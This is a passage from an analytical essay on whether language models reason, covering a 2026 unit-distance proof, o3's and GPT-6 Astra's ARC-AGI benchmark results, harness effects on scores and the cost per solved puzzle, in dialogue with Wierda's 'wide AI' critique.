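Here *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and *D* measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems. This is an upper limit, so it allows a model to do badly on unfamiliar problems but doesn't require it to. The same kind of limit would apply to a learner that everyone agreed could reason.

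### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved an open mathematics problem, the unit distance problem, in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was unfamiliar in an important respect, because nobody had written down a solution for the model to imitate.

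Other results came with more outside help. Quanta Magazine also notes that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in fields from combinatorics to number theory. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

These results make it hard to maintain that the models produce only the form of reasoning. In formal logic, a step is valid because of its form. *B* follows from "*A*" and "if *A* then *B*", whatever *A* and *B* are about. Lean checks only this form, so a text that merely resembled a proof would fail at its first gap. If every step has the right form, the text is a proof rather than an approximation of one.

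Wierda could answer that this is true of the product but not of the process. In the Quanta article, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold works by enormously complex statistical associations, and people use it without knowing what those associations are. Excellent results don't show that a system reasons. But AlphaFold's output is a shape, whereas a proof is a chain of inferences that some process had to find.

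The model doesn't always deserve all the credit for these results. Tao took part in the work on the 67 problems, and Kambhampati told Quanta that the best reasoning models often sit inside ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. But outside help doesn't rule out reasoning in the model's own contribution, any more than a supervisor's advice rules it out in a doctoral student's.

A proof checker also contributes less than it might seem. Lean can reject a bad step, and its error messages help with repairs, but it will also accept any number of true lemmas that bring the goal no closer, so somebody or something else has to propose the useful ones. Kambhampati and colleagues raise a subtler version of the objection, which is that checkers also contribute during training. Rewarding outputs that pass gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model, which they describe as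 "compiling reasoning into retrieval". That may well be how the ability arises, but a chess master also learns to recognize good moves through thousands of corrected mistakes, and Wierda himself says that most human intelligence is automation of this kind.

The unit distance proof avoids most of the dispute over credit. When Quanta's reporter asked whether Lean had helped, Bubeck answered that the model reasons as a human would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Outsiders can't inspect how the model reached the proof, because OpenAI published only a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. This makes it harder to judge whether the trace is faithful, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, since a correct proof could come from a chain with many steps that contributed nothing to it.

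Mathematics is unusual, though, because a checker can settle whether the steps hold. Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason" in fields that have no such checker. For example, nothing like Lean can certify a summary of a pensions paper, and a reader who checks the trace to find out what went wrong may be reading decorative steps.

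## What o3's benchmark scores showed and what they cost

The answers to ARC-AGI puzzles are also easy to check, and o3's success with them prompted another of Wierda's posts, "Let's call GPT and Friends: 'Wide AI' (and not 'AGI')". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do roughly any mental task a person can. In his summary, Wierda notes that o3 (which he calls "GPT-3o") had done very well on the benchmark, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed the company was confident it could build AGI. Wierda thinks this "may be based on confusions around 'learning'". He proposes calling systems like GPT "wide" AI, to distinguish them from both narrow and general AI.

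Altman made the claim in a blog post of 5 January 2025. Metro Silicon Valley's *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail* quotes him as writing that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

### Narrow, wide and general AI

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, couldn't play checkers, so it is a clear case of narrow AI. GPT models aren't narrow, since they can translate, write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, but they may have this range only because their training covered all those subjects. Wierda probably distinguishes a wide system, which has many skills, from a general one, which can also acquire skills that nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

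The confusion about "learning" is then probably between two uses of the word. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes pre-training, in which a model detects patterns in vast amounts of text, and few-shot learning, in which it makes good predictions in a new domain from a handful of examples. The paper puts the second kind of "learn" in quotation marks. Training changes the model's parameters, slowly and at great expense. Few-shot learning is quick because it changes only the context, but the model retains nothing once the context is gone. A person can work out a rule from three examples and still remember it next week. On this reading, Wierda suspects that Altman combines the two kinds of learning and mistakes the result for the human ability.

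Erik Larson, a critic of AI hype who doesn't mention Wierda, uses the same term in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025). He argues that engineers must always translate a problem into a form that a computer can work on and then specify the steps, which confines a system to its domain. Language models work on text by predicting the next token, so he sees their breadth as only "broader imitation". But text can describe an unusually wide range of problems, including grids of coloured squares and the game of checkers, which Deep Blue had no way to represent. Larson also took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign that this approach had reached its limits, but the results of 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

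### The result of December 2024

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers to old puzzles are of little use. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out a puzzle that o3 failed even at its most expensive setting. The solution was to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle in its path blue.

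The older GPT models did very badly on these puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% four years later. A preview version of o3 then scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's cost limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. These are its results on the 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize had not published:

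| | Within the cost limit | Above the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing by the number of attempts shows that the extra inference-time compute went into more attempts, not longer chains of thought. OpenAI ran the model 1,024 times on each puzzle instead of six, and some procedure then selected an answer. If a chain of thought is one level of indirection, these repeated runs add a second, which raised the score by about 12 percentage points.

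### Search, or trial and error

François Chollet, who created the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, had until then described language models much as Wierda does. He said they store millions of small programs absorbed from human text, then retrieve and apply the one that fits the prompt. In his view, this can produce any amount of skill but can't handle novelty, which requires combining stored pieces into a new program. Chollet thought o3 could do this, and guessed that it searches through possible chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language, using a second model to rate how promising they are. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that GPT-4 could not have achieved it with any amount of extra computation.

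Chollet and Wierda therefore disagree about what the additional step achieves. Chollet thinks adapting to something new consists of recombining known pieces while answering, whereas Wierda sees only a more roundabout approximation. Chollet also saw weaknesses in o3's version of the method. A program in a formal language can be run on the example grids to see whether it works, but another model has to evaluate a chain of thought, and that evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar material. He also thought the system depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts. A month later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned without such examples, which suggests that this dependence is avoidable.

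He admitted that his account of the mechanism was speculation. OpenAI has described reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and analysts who looked for a separate search program in o1 found no sign of one. Whatever the mechanism, the case for real adaptation depends on whether the puzzles were really new to o3 and whether solving them takes more than trial and error.

Critics doubted both. ARC puzzles are well suited to a program that tries many combinations of predefined operations. Suppose a programmer lists 50 operations, such as rotating the grid, mirroring it or recolouring a shape. There are only 50³, or 125,000, ways to apply three in a row, so a computer can test them all and keep whichever turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Chollet himself notes that simple enumeration of this kind had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute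 competition entries could score 81% on the benchmark's private puzzles.

The critics are right about the benchmark, but mass trial is a poor explanation of o3's first score because six attempts are too few. Each attempt was long enough to contain many discarded ideas, but 56,000 tokens are too few to test 125,000 combinations, so the model must have been good at choosing which ideas to try.

It is harder to assess how new the puzzles were to o3, because OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. One forum post complained about this under the title *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*. "Cheated" is too harsh, since the training set is meant for training and the test puzzles had rules of their own. Practice with the format and the recurring concepts must still have helped, but nobody could tell by how much, because ARC Prize had not tested a version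 without it.

Chollet soon played down the result. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced the day after Altman's post, he called ARC-AGI-1, the original version, the most basic test of its kind possible. He said that passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but "says rather little" about how close a system is to a person. He had also written that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out that the name suggests otherwise. The puzzles were called ARC until the organisers rebranded them for their competition.

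Chollet thought o3 could adapt, but he agreed with Wierda that it wasn't AGI. The December result doesn't count against the label "wide" if the word means only "not yet general". If it means that a system can't go beyond what its training prepared it for, "non-zero" is already a problem for the label.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version that had made headlines. It could also read images, and it had less computation available for each answer. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the drop from 75.7% doesn't show how much training on ARC puzzles had contributed to the earlier score.

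The high setting produced no usable score because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. Answers that took longer were more often wrong. On puzzles that both settings solved, "high" consistently used more tokens than "medium" to reach the same answer. These results fit Wierda's "always costly" better than his "sometimes powerful".

o3 did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that combines several interacting rules in one puzzle, scoring 1.9% at low and 2.9% at medium. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that ordinary people average 60%, and that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30%, and it scored far lower than that. A system that had learned to work out unfamiliar rules should not have fallen from 53% to 3% when the rules became more complicated. In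 the spring of 2025, "wide" was a good description of o3.

A hobby project also makes o3's score on the older puzzles look less impressive. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that he trained from scratch, only on ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It can't produce a sentence of English, yet it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It learns by adjusting its parameters on the example grids of the puzzles it has to solve, whereas o3's parameters stay fixed. Since a narrow system can score about as high as the released o3 did, a score in this range is no evidence of generality.

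### How the newer puzzles fell

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon rose. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to one puzzle in response to feedback, the theme of that year. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq built software around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reached 75%, above the human average, without retraining the model.

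Chollet's explanation for part of this rise would support Wierda's critique. In an article reproduced by the forum posters wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computation in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, using published puzzles to generate more of them. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. Doing this widens what a model covers until it includes the test. The estimate is Chollet's own, though, and concerns the 40 to 50% scores that models had reached by December 2025.

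ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model, launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

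The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI proclaimed the AGI era based on the higher figure. A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model remembers between requests. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

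The headline overstates the objection. The adapted harness lets the model keep its own earlier work but contains no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse. The adapted harness does mean that the two figures measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports both.

How Astra played the games matters more to Wierda's distinction than the percentage. It recorded how objects moved and interacted in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played, and used these notes to plan its moves. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This comes close to acquiring a skill as efficiently as a human, at least for small games with fixed rules, and is much more than o3 could do. A critic who calls Astra "wide" can no longer mean that it fails to work out unfamiliar rules.

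But Astra still learns in context. Playing the games doesn't change its parameters, so what it worked out is lost unless somebody saves the notes and supplies them again. If Wierda's complaint about "learning" is that these systems acquire nothing lasting from experience, the scores don't refute it. Nor do they show that he is wrong to refuse to call a benchmark result AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either, because the games are closed and predictable in a way the world isn't. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and says the key question is how robustly it can build such models of a game. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the November version solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

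### What a solved puzzle costs

Wierda's "always costly" could refer to the price of a token, to the number of tokens in an answer or to the cost of getting a problem solved. They are connected:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per task ÷ share of tasks solved

ARC Prize first reported that o3's December 2024 run on the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 for six attempts at each, or about $17 a puzzle. It gave no figure for the more expensive run, so Willison multiplied that figure by 172 and got $1,148,444, or about $2,900 a puzzle. His estimate was probably too high, because the two runs' token counts differ by a factor of only 86 on the public puzzles, although the factor is about 170 on the semi-private ones.

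OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so every dollar figure rests on the price of some other model. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which raised its estimates tenfold. In December 2025 it switched again, to the price of o3-pro. For the semi-private puzzles, the same tokens come to:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 attempts | Per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
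|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

o3's smaller run solved 75.7% of the puzzles and, at the latest price, cost about $35 per correct answer. The larger run solved 11.8 more per hundred for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

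In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. But a price cut for one model doesn't mean that the best model gets cheaper. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, more than o3 cost at launch.

At medium effort, the released o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle attempted, but it solved so few that each success cost about $87. ARC Prize puts the cost of the winning competition entry at $0.20 a puzzle, which worked out at about 83 cents per success on a comparable set.

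The figures for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 contradict "always costly" more directly, because ARC Prize ran the same model at several reasoning settings, including none:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
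| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

With the adapted harness, each increase in reasoning lowered the total cost. With the standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored far higher, probably because a model that plans badly takes more turns, and every turn costs money. Extra reasoning can only add to the cost of a question that needs one short answer, but in a long task, Wierda's additional level of indirection can save more money than it costs.

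Astra is still expensive compared with a person. The semi-private set has 55 games, so its best run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.
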